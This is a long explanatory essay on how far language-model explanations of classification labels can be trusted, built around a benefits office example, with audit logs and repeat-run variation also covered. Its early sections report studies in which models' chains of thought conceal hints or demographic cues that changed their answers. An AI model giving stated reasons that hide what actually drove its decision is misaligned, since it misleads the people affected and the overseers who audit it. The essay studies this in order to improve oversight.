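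If the model writes the label first, the label is already part of its input when it writes the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the label. If the model writes the reason first, the reason influences the label, but so does the letter. The surname at the bottom of the letter can therefore affect the label without appearing in the reason, and it can also affect which parts of the letter the reason mentions. The office can't detect either effect by reading the reason. Asking for a reason also changes the prompt, which can change the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which such requests made models less accurate.

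A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Its faithfulness is difficult to check directly because the mechanisms that produced the answer are hard to read. Researchers therefore usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains.

### Changing one factor at a time

In the usual test, an experimenter runs the model on an input and records the answer. She then changes one factor, for example by adding a sentence or swapping a name, and runs the model again. If the answer changes, she checks whether the stated reason mentions that factor.

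The office could take 500 letters that the model marked "urgent" and add to each the line "a friend who used to work for you says this is routine". Suppose the model now marks 60 of them "routine", and its stated reasons mention the friend for 20 of those. The reasons were faithful in a third of the relevant cases. The other 440 letters are excluded because the added line didn't change their labels.

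This line of work began with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion attributed to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as rationalising answers they had derived from "superficial cues in the prompt".

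In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. By Young's account, they inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is no safer than a brief one. When further training made models rely on the hints more, their reasoning still mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

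Young repeated the test with twelve open-weight reasoning models, again including DeepSeek-R1. He used 498 questions with four options each, picked a wrong option at random as the target, and pointed to it with each of the six hints in turn. The hints included statements that a Stanford professor believed the target answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. He counted a hint as influential if the model chose the target with the hint but not without it. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text; the sixth only reordered the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

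By this measure, the reasoning was faithful in 69.7% of the influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Model size explained almost none of the difference. The type of hint mattered more, and the rate was 79.4% for unauthorised access, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the earlier answer. The figure for the professor is worrying for a benefits office, since people often enclose a note from a doctor or councillor with their letters.

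These percentages also depend heavily on the scoring method. Young's second method first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% for that hint when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A chain of thought that notes the professor's view, works through the question and arrives at the professor's answer on other grounds would pass the word search, but the judge might reject it. A reader could learn from it that the hint was there, which may be enough for someone who only wants to spot suspicious material, but an applicant couldn't learn from it what decided the case.

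For DeepSeek-R1, Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment. The difference between the two studies therefore doesn't show that newer models are more faithful.

He also searched the chain of thought and the final answer that a user would see for words related to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Testing this would require knowing how often final answers leave out other parts of the reasoning. In either case, an office that stores only the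 final answer with its short justification loses most of the mentions.

### Objections to the hint tests

One objection is that the same model can give different answers to the same input by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore argues that a single run shouldn't count as definitive evidence about faithfulness. If an answer changed by chance, the model's stated reasoning was right to leave out the hint.

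Young's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of accidental changes. The hint about unauthorised access moved 54% of all answers to the target, far too many to be chance. The hint about an earlier answer moved only 11% (650 cases), while reordering the options moved 3% (186 cases). If about 186 of the 650 changes were also accidental, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about half of the remaining cases, rather than 35.5%. Half is still a poor rate, but the correction is large enough that anyone running such a test should repeat each run several times.

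It is also debatable whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims in its subtitle that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look again at option B and find a genuine argument for it, and that argument would be part of what produced the answer. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Parcalabescu and Frank made the related point that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside.

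I think this is right about the tests, but it doesn't help the office much. If a surname changes the label and the stated reason leaves it out, the reason misleads the person who reads it, whatever happened inside the model. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested models on ordinary yes-or-no questions, looking for cases such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that logically contradict each other, with different arguments for each. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

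### Names on a CV

Hiring is the best-studied case in which such an omission could harm someone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job candidates by deciding, yes or no, whether to interview them. They used real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

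These instructions worked in a bare prompt, where each of the four open models tested chose to interview Black and White candidates at rates less than two percentage points apart. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias persisted when the researchers removed all phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

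The commercial models' bias disappeared when they had to reason before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched this reasoning for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 CVs changed with the name, and none of its reasoning mentioned this.

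D is the difference between the scores of the two labels. A name that shifts D slightly changes the decision only for candidates whose D is already close to zero. Their qualifications largely determine the two scores, but the name determines which is higher. A rationale about their experience and skills can be entirely true and still omit the name's influence, which changed the decision and which a rejected candidate would want to contest.

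Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness depends on the task. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard mathematical problem, so those steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. But it can decide on a CV without them and still produce a plausible rationale. Sorting letters seems closer to deciding on CVs.

### How much a stated reason predicts

These experiments look for failures, but a stated reason that fails them could still be quite informative about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how informative stated reasons are. They reasoned that a faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the model's decisions on similar inputs.

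Their observers were other language models. Each saw a question and the first model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question, once without its explanation and once with it. If A is the proportion of correct predictions, the measure is

gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

An observer who improves from 70% to 80% has gained 10 of the 30 points available, or 33%. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly short descriptions of patients, employees or bank customers that called for a yes or no answer. The second question in a pair usually came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two features.

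All 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, gave explanations that helped observers predict their behaviour, with gains between 11% and 36.5%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight ahead and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it had the car swerve.

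Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, which the researchers take as evidence of some privileged self-knowledge. The difference is consistent across model families but small. For the Qwen 3 family, the gain was 34.2% with the models' own explanations and 31.2% with the other models' explanations. Across the five families, the other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was what another competent reader might have guessed about the answer.

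This positive result is compatible with the hiring experiment. If a name changes one decision in ten, an explanation that mentions only skills will help an observer predict most of the others, even though it leaves out the name's influence. The measure is an average, and Mayne and colleagues accept that it may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. The office could reasonably use stated reasons to learn what its classifier usually responds to, but it shouldn't send one to the woman as the reason for her label.

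### Asking what would have changed the label

She might ask, more practically, what her letter would have had to contain for the model to mark it "urgent". The model will answer this too, and the office can test this answer by changing the letter and running it again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models could say what would change their decisions. They made up small datasets with two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and asked each model to decide, for example, whether the person earned more than $50,000. Each dataset contained every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. Once a model had decided every case, the researchers could identify the smallest change that would reverse any given decision. They then asked the model for a change that would reverse a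 decision, and had it decide the altered case in a fresh conversation.

The models' suggestions nearly always reversed the decision, but mostly because the changes were so large. When asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Similarly, telling the woman that her letter would have been urgent if she had been homeless, starving and seriously ill would not show her what smaller change would have been enough.

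When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the models instead tended to suggest changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of suggestions that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across the three datasets, the models found the exact minimum in only 15% of cases, and no model found it in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. A clerk who relied on such an answer might tell an applicant that a small correction would be enough when it would not.

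The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the failures. The reasoning models could compare the sizes of different changes almost perfectly, so they did not fail for lack of that skill. An unstable decision boundary was not the cause either, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. In a sample of 30 chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers leave open whether better training could teach a model to predict its own answers.

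### Explaining a label without the model's word for it

The office can remove parts of the letter and see how the label probabilities change, instead of asking the model. Suppose "urgent" has a probability of 67% with the whole letter and 40% without the sentence about Friday. Removing the sentence lowers D from about 0.7 to −0.4, so the sentence contributed about 1.1. Repeating this for every word or sentence shows which parts made the label more or less likely. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, do this more systematically. They fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's output for inputs close to the original, and use that model's weights as the explanation.

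Mayne and colleagues point out that both methods assume a linear structure, in which each part contributes separately and the contributions add up. Letters often don't fit this assumption. If the woman mentions the eviction twice, deleting either mention may leave D almost unchanged, and the eviction would then seem irrelevant in a word-by-word test. Deleting words can also leave text unlike any letter the office would receive. If the provider returns only the label, most deletions will appear to have no effect, because the label changes only when D crosses zero.

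Researchers can often learn more by changing a feature that a reader would recognise, such as a letter's formality, across many letters. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a few inputs and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it writes two versions of every input, one with the feature and one without. The classifier makes a decision on each version, and the researchers count the pairs in which the decisions differ.

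Suppose the office does this for formality with 1,000 letters. In 40 pairs only the formal version is labelled "urgent", and in 15 only the informal one is. If formality made no difference, the 55 changes should divide about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Testing many features makes chance findings more likely, so the method divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features. With 25 features the threshold is 0.2%, and the result for formality is still below it. Another model then checks the reasoning in the pairs that changed. If formality appears as a justification in no more than 30% of them, the method reports it as an unverbalised bias.

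Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models, using invented loan and university applications and the CVs from the hiring experiment. They again found effects that favoured women and minority candidates, mostly of 2 to 6 percentage points, as well as effects that nobody had specified in advance. Two Gemma models approved loans 3 to 4 points more often when the application was formal in tone, and 3 to 5 points more often when it suggested good English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models did. It sometimes mentioned them only to call them irrelevant, though its decisions could still depend on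 them.

The method needs only inputs and outputs, so an office that rents its model can use it. When the researchers planted 40 secret biases in a model's instructions, the method detected 34. But it can find only features that a person or a model has suggested. Rewriting a letter to sound formal may also change its content, and a quality check rejected 42% of the suggested features for problems like this. Even a clear result describes only a tendency across many letters, so to find out whether the tone of the woman's own letter mattered, the office would have to rewrite that letter and run both versions several times.

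With access to the model's weights, researchers can also look at the lists of numbers inside it. Karvonen and Marks ran their open models on short texts about people of different races and genders and averaged the lists for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ. (They rescale it first, so that numbers that vary a lot do not dominate.) For any list v, the product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction. The researchers then replace v with

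v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If White-associated names average 3 along u and Black-associated names average 1, then b is 2, and every list gets the value 2 in that direction while its other components stay as they were. The software does this in every layer and at every token, for both race and gender.

This reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to under 1 point. It also worked when there were no names and the only clue was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black university, even though the directions came from texts about names. Scores on a broad exam of general knowledge fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models, but by 3.7 points for the fourth, Gemma 3 12B.

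Editing goes further into the computation than the other methods here, but an office can't use it on a model it reaches only through an interface. Editing also removes an influence that somebody already suspected, so it wouldn't tell the office why the woman's letter was labelled "routine".

### Putting the rule outside the model

A stronger remedy is to design the classifier so that the stated reason determines the label. The model extracts facts from the text, and an explicit rule turns the facts into a label. Young mentions an early version by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a small program and the program computes the answer. Because the program carries out the second step, it is a faithful account of that step.

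Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, built a classifier for an insurance company that had to decide who was at fault in car accidents. It labels a written statement "not liable", "split liability" or "liable" from the insured driver's point of view. The classifier uses BERT, an older language model that processes text but does not generate it, so the results may not carry over to a prompted chatbot.

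An expert defined eight concepts, such as "insured vehicle liable" and "claimant took no defensive action", and two contractors marked sentences that expressed them in 2,000 statements. The average of the marked sentences for a concept, as lists of numbers, is its prototype. The classifier compares every sentence of a new statement with each prototype. If d is the distance between them, their similarity is

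log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is large for a close match and near zero for a distant one. For each concept the classifier keeps the best match in the statement, and it calculates the score of each label as a weighted sum of these eight values. The expert fixed the sign of every weight, so evidence for "insured vehicle liable" always counts towards the label "liable". Training could change only the size of the weights. Researchers call designs that force a decision through named concepts concept bottleneck models.

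Accuracy fell by an average of 7.34 percentage points over two datasets, the insurance statements and a public set of beer reviews. Kenny and Shah call this the regulation performance trade-off, but in their results the named concepts account for less than half of the drop.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy, insurance | Accuracy, beer reviews | Strongest concept matches the human label, insurance |
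|---|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 68.7% | 84.2% | – |
| Separate sentences, concepts without human labels | 63.3% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| Separate sentences, concepts with human labels | 60.8% | 77.4% | 45.9% |
| Sentences averaged in context, concepts with human labels | 66.3% | 81.4% | 19.8% |

On the insurance data, the classifier lost 5.4 of the 7.9 points when it read each sentence in isolation, before any human labels were used. A version that read the sentences in context lost 2.4 points, but its strongest concept matched the human label only a fifth of the time. An organisation could therefore keep most of the accuracy by accepting concepts that don't mean what their names suggest, but this would defeat the purpose of using concepts to explain labels.

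Kenny and Shah also ran a pilot study with eight of the company's claims adjusters, who each classified eight statements. For half of the statements, the adjusters saw the classifier's label and the sentence that most influenced the label. They averaged 110 seconds per statement with this help and 123 without it, a difference well within the variation between people. The statistically significant result in the study comes from comparing the five adjusters who were faster with the help to the three who were slower, and groups chosen for their opposite results will almost inevitably differ. The adjusters made only one mistake in total, so the pilot couldn't show whether the help made them more accurate. It also included no black-box assistant for comparison.

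For the benefits office, the equivalent is the scorecard from section one. A prompted model would fill in the lines, and an ordinary program would work out the label from them. The model could also quote a sentence from the letter for each entry. If the woman's letter were labelled "routine", a caseworker could find the eviction date blank and see the mistake from the letter's sentence about Friday.

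How the model extracts the facts remains opaque, though. It may recognise a threat of eviction more often in a formal letter than in an angry one, and when it misses the threat, the program applies its rule correctly to the wrong facts. Errors also accumulate across entries. If the card has three entries and the model gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, about one letter in seven has at least one wrong entry.

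The design reveals more when its concepts are more factual. Kenny and Shah deliberately chose broad concepts like "insured vehicle liable" over specific ones like "ran a red light", so that they would apply to more accidents. But learning that a sentence resembled other sentences about liable drivers does little to explain why the insured driver is liable. That judgment is made in the extraction step, where nobody can inspect it. The two contractors, whose marks were supposed to define the concepts, agreed on them only 61% of the time, even when overlapping passages counted as agreement.

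Entries that the model leaves blank are the hardest to check. A caseworker can compare a quoted sentence with the letter in seconds, but she has to read the whole letter to confirm that it mentions no eviction. The office could have caseworkers read a random sample of the letters with blank entries to estimate how often the model misses an eviction, but this wouldn't identify which of the unread letters mention one.

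## System designs and repeat runs: what an audit trail can establish

The office cannot rely on the model's explanation of a label, but it can keep an independent record of how its system produced the label. The record's usefulness depends on what the office recorded and whether anyone could have altered it since.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a general design for audit trails. One of its examples is a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day, with which prompt and settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

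The design attaches small pieces of code, called emitters, to the tools an organisation already uses. Emitters write entries to a common log when certain events occur. During development, these include the start of a training run and the result of an evaluation. Later events include a new version going live, a change to the prompt or settings, a request to the model and its response, and the opening of an incident. Every entry has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

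The same log records people's decisions. An approval authorises a change such as a new model version. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, and an attestation is a signed statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records who made the decision, the reason, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents.

Suppose the head of casework approves version 12 of the benefits office's prompt on 3 March, for letters about housing only. On 10 March a logging component records that version 12 went live for all letters. An auditor who filters the log by deployment would find both entries and see that nobody had approved the wider use. The office could also make the software refuse to deploy a version without a matching approval.

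The log is append-only, so people and programs can add entries but not change old ones. Auditors get tools to check that the entries are intact, reconstruct the history of a deployment, compare two versions and export selected entries as evidence. The system can also log these exports to record who looked at what.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is feasible. They describe the extra effort as modest but report no measurements of speed or storage, and no trial with auditors. They use the bank example again to explain how investigators could use the log, but only as a thought experiment. They call for studies of how people use such logs and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

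A test from finance gives some support to using common identifiers. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested a language model as an auditor on 44 records of AI agents developing trading strategies, allowing it a fixed number of lookups. When the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and the researchers could replay none of the decisions. A patient human might find more in unorganised files, but an office that handles thousands of letters a week can't rely on its staff to search that patiently.

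### The record of one classification

Most events in this design concern the whole system. The woman's lawyer will ask about one letter, and the office needs a much more detailed entry to answer that question.

| What to record | For the woman's letter | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input exactly as sent | The text after scanning, redaction and cutting to length | The sentence about Friday may never have reached the model |
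| Full prompt | The instructions, including the definition of "urgent" | Someone may have changed the definition since |
| Model version | The provider's exact version name, or a fingerprint of the office's own copy | A product name can cover several models |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit, any blocking of tokens | The same model can give another label under other settings |
| Label set | "urgent" and "routine", in that order | A missing option can force a wrong label |
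| Raw output | The complete reply, before any program reads it | The program may have misread it |
| Probabilities | 0.62 and 0.31, before rescaling | A near tie otherwise looks like a clear case |
| Later action | Which pile the letter went to, and when someone opened it | The label did its harm through this step |
| Responsible person | Who approved the prompt, and who acted on the label | Somebody has to answer for the result |

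The first row is easy to get wrong, because software often changes a document before the model receives it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a model to look for signs of mental illness, drug misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. To protect people's privacy, they removed 6.9% of the words before the logs left the force. They also joined entries about the same incident and split the 576 longest logs into pieces of at most 400 words, which the model classified separately. Anyone who later checked a label against the original log would not be reading the same text the model classified.

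*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) shows why the raw output matters. When its software could not find a permitted decision in a model's reply, it filled in the last label on the list, which was "investigate" for one task and "quarantine" for another. The stored records do not distinguish these defaults from labels the model produced. If the benefits office used similar software and listed "routine" last, its log might show "routine" for a letter even though the model's reply was unreadable.

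A complete record of this kind contains a lot of personal information. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little of it as possible. By default, their library stores a digest (a short string of characters calculated from the text) of each request and response, with an optional short preview. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for safety engineers that also stores only digests of prompts and responses unless the user asks for the full text.

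An auditor can use a digest to confirm that a text is the one the system sent, but only if somebody still has the text. If the office has kept the letter but not the shortened version that went to the model, the digests won't match, and the auditor won't know why. A digest also does little to conceal a one-word reply, because anyone can calculate the digests of "urgent" and "routine" and see which is in the log. It is better to keep the full text in the case file, under the same access rules as the letter, and put its digest and location in the log. How long the office must or may keep the text is a legal question.

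The office may be unable to record some information, including any instructions the provider adds and any probabilities it withholds. Some models also don't let the customer choose the settings. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes, for example, that GPT-5 has no adjustable temperature.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

The office has a motive to alter the log after the woman loses her flat, and a hash chain makes this harder. It uses a function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 64-character digest. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

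In the library by Ojewale and colleagues, the software calculates each entry's digest from the content of the entry together with the digest of the one before:

digest of entry n = H(content of entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented digests shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
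|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 10.14, letter 5512, label "routine" | GENESIS | 7f2a |
| 2 | Monday 10.15, letter 5513, label "urgent" | 7f2a | c91e |
| 3 | Three weeks later, caseworker opens letter 5512 | c91e | 04bd |

If someone changes "routine" to "urgent" in entry 1, an auditor who recalculates the digest gets, say, e630 instead of 7f2a, and knows that the entry has changed. If the culprit also replaces 7f2a with e630, entry 2's digest no longer matches, because it was calculated from 7f2a. To hide the change, the culprit would have to recalculate every digest from the altered entry to the end of the log.

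Someone who can overwrite the whole file could rebuild the chain in seconds with a short program, because the function is public and involves no secret. The new chain would pass every check. Keeping a copy of the latest digest where the office cannot change it protects against this. If an ombudsman had received 04bd when the caseworker opened the letter, the ombudsman would notice that the rebuilt chain ended in a different digest.

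Deleting the end of the log is even simpler. Without entry 3, the first two entries still fit together, and nothing in them shows that there was a third. Auditors can detect a missing end only if they know from another source how the chain should end, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Their design allows for digital signatures and outside timestamping services, which could supply that information, but the library stores only the chain. If an office sent its latest digest to the ombudsman every evening, at most one day's entries would be unprotected.

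A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when it was made. If a clerk records that a caseworker checked the letter when nobody did, the chain preserves the false entry like any other. It also doesn't reveal a decision that nobody logged. Someone could run a letter three times and record only the run that gave the label they wanted. An auditor can sometimes catch this by comparing the log with records kept by others. If the provider billed the office for 1,040 requests and the log contains 1,000, the difference needs an explanation.

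### Running the same letter again

For many systems, an auditor cannot reliably check a log entry by sending the recorded input to the model again and comparing the labels, because the same input can give different labels.

The simplest cause is deliberate. If the software draws labels at random according to their probabilities, and the model gives one label 0.8 and the other 0.2, two runs agree with a probability of

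0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

An accurate log would therefore fail the test almost a third of the time. The probabilities for the woman's letter are even closer, at two thirds for "urgent" and one third for "routine", so two runs on it would agree only 56% of the time.

If the office's software works this way, the model favoured "urgent" but a random draw put her letter in the slow pile. Chance would then be part of the reason it was labelled "routine". Any reason the model gave would leave this out, but an auditor could work it out from a log of the probabilities and settings.

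The setting that controls the amount of randomness is the temperature, T. The software divides all the scores by T before it turns them into probabilities, so for two labels the formula becomes

P(urgent) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/T))

At a temperature of 1, her letter has a 67% chance of being labelled "urgent". At 0.7, the chance rises to 73%. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always choosing the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

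Relins and Birks measured how much random draws affect a model's labels. They used a small model, Llama 3 8B, adjusted for the task and run at a temperature of 0.7. It judged 3,850 texts five times for each of the four signs of vulnerability, making 77,000 classifications. The labels "none", "weak", "moderate" and "strong" described the strength of the evidence. When most runs chose "none", all five agreed in the great majority of cases. When most chose "strong", all five agreed only about half to two thirds of the time, and "moderate" was less stable still. The researchers eventually dropped the four levels because the model could not distinguish them consistently across runs.

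Average agreement over all cases would have made the system look very stable, because 85% of the majority labels were "none". The benefits office could be misled in the same way if most of its letters are plainly routine, so it should measure agreement separately for the letters that at least one run marks "urgent".

Agreement between runs doesn't make a label correct. Relins and Birks reviewed 34 pieces of text that the model had labelled as strong evidence of drug misuse, a label that required at least three of the five runs to agree. They rejected or downgraded 18 of the labels. The model had often treated a single instance of drug use as a lasting problem or confused drugs with alcohol, and it repeated these mistakes.

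Disagreement between runs can still be a useful warning. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran several models ten times on texts that people had also labelled. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the people disagreed about and 11% of those they agreed on. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 6% and 1%, so the same check would have missed most of the difficult texts. The office could send letters with changing labels to a caseworker, but it would first have to find out whether its own model changes its labels on the letters that people find difficult.

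### Why greedy decoding also varies

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, the same letter sometimes gets a different label on a repeat run because of the way computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because the computer rounds along the way. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions, and changing their order can slightly change its final scores.

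Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order changes. A provider's computer processes requests from many customers in a batch because this is much faster. How the software divides up the additions depends partly on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. Repeating exactly the same batch would give the same result, but the office has no control over the other customers' requests. The score of the woman's letter can therefore depend on how many people were using the service at 10.14 on Monday.

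Batching may not be the only cause. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that a model could give different outputs even when it processed one request at a time, because of a standard software component for one of the model's operations. In one case, a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to put another token first. The outputs became identical once they switched the component off.

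A change this small can reverse only a close decision. If rounding shifts D by an amount δ, the probability P of a label changes by roughly

P × (1 − P) × δ

If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points and one of 99% by only 0.1 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this pattern by running four models 50 times on each prompt, on four kinds of processor. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly varied. The amount of variation was similar for all the models, including versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

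The researchers conclude that one may be able to use the probabilities from a single run to estimate the risk that another run would give a different result. For a greedy classifier whose first token is the label, a shift of 0.1 in D could reverse a label only if its probability was between about 47.5% and 52.5%. The woman's letter, at 67%, would be labelled "urgent" every time. The office can therefore use the recorded probabilities to see which labels a repeat run might change.

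This doesn't work as well for a model that reasons before it answers. Its label may have a probability of 99% given the reasoning it has written, but a small change in a token's score early in that reasoning can lead to different reasoning and another label. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented in 2025, found that small rounding differences in early tokens could grow in this way and affect accuracy.

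### How often the answers change

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic attempt to measure how much a model's answers vary between repeat runs. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, each answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times at a temperature of 0. The set closest to a two-label classifier asks whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. Depending on the model, all ten runs gave the same answer to between 84.8% and 99.6% of these questions. On college mathematics, the figure was only 50% for GPT-4o and 7% for Mixtral. Models with longer outputs tended to be less consistent. The variation disappeared when the researchers ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding it up.

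Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A one-word label would have ended long before the outputs diverged. The test used only one prompt, but its result agrees with Atil and colleagues' finding that short outputs are more stable.

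In newer measurements, the rate is mostly a few per cent or less. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, varied only how busy the server was, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. Qi and colleagues report that 2 of 188 requests produced a different instruction to an outside program when the composition of the batch changed. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) covers a task closer to the office's. Across five runs at temperature 0, the standard deviation of its models' accuracy never exceeded 0.008, but again, individual labels can change while accuracy stays steady.

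*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. It measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For DeepSeek-V4 Pro in its reasoning mode, kappa stayed around 0.77 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0 to 1. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.78 would mean that two runs disagree on 11% of the items. This variation is not surprising in a model that reasons at length before it answers, but an office that chose such a model for its accuracy would have to accept that many of its labels might not repeat.

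### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first corrected version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

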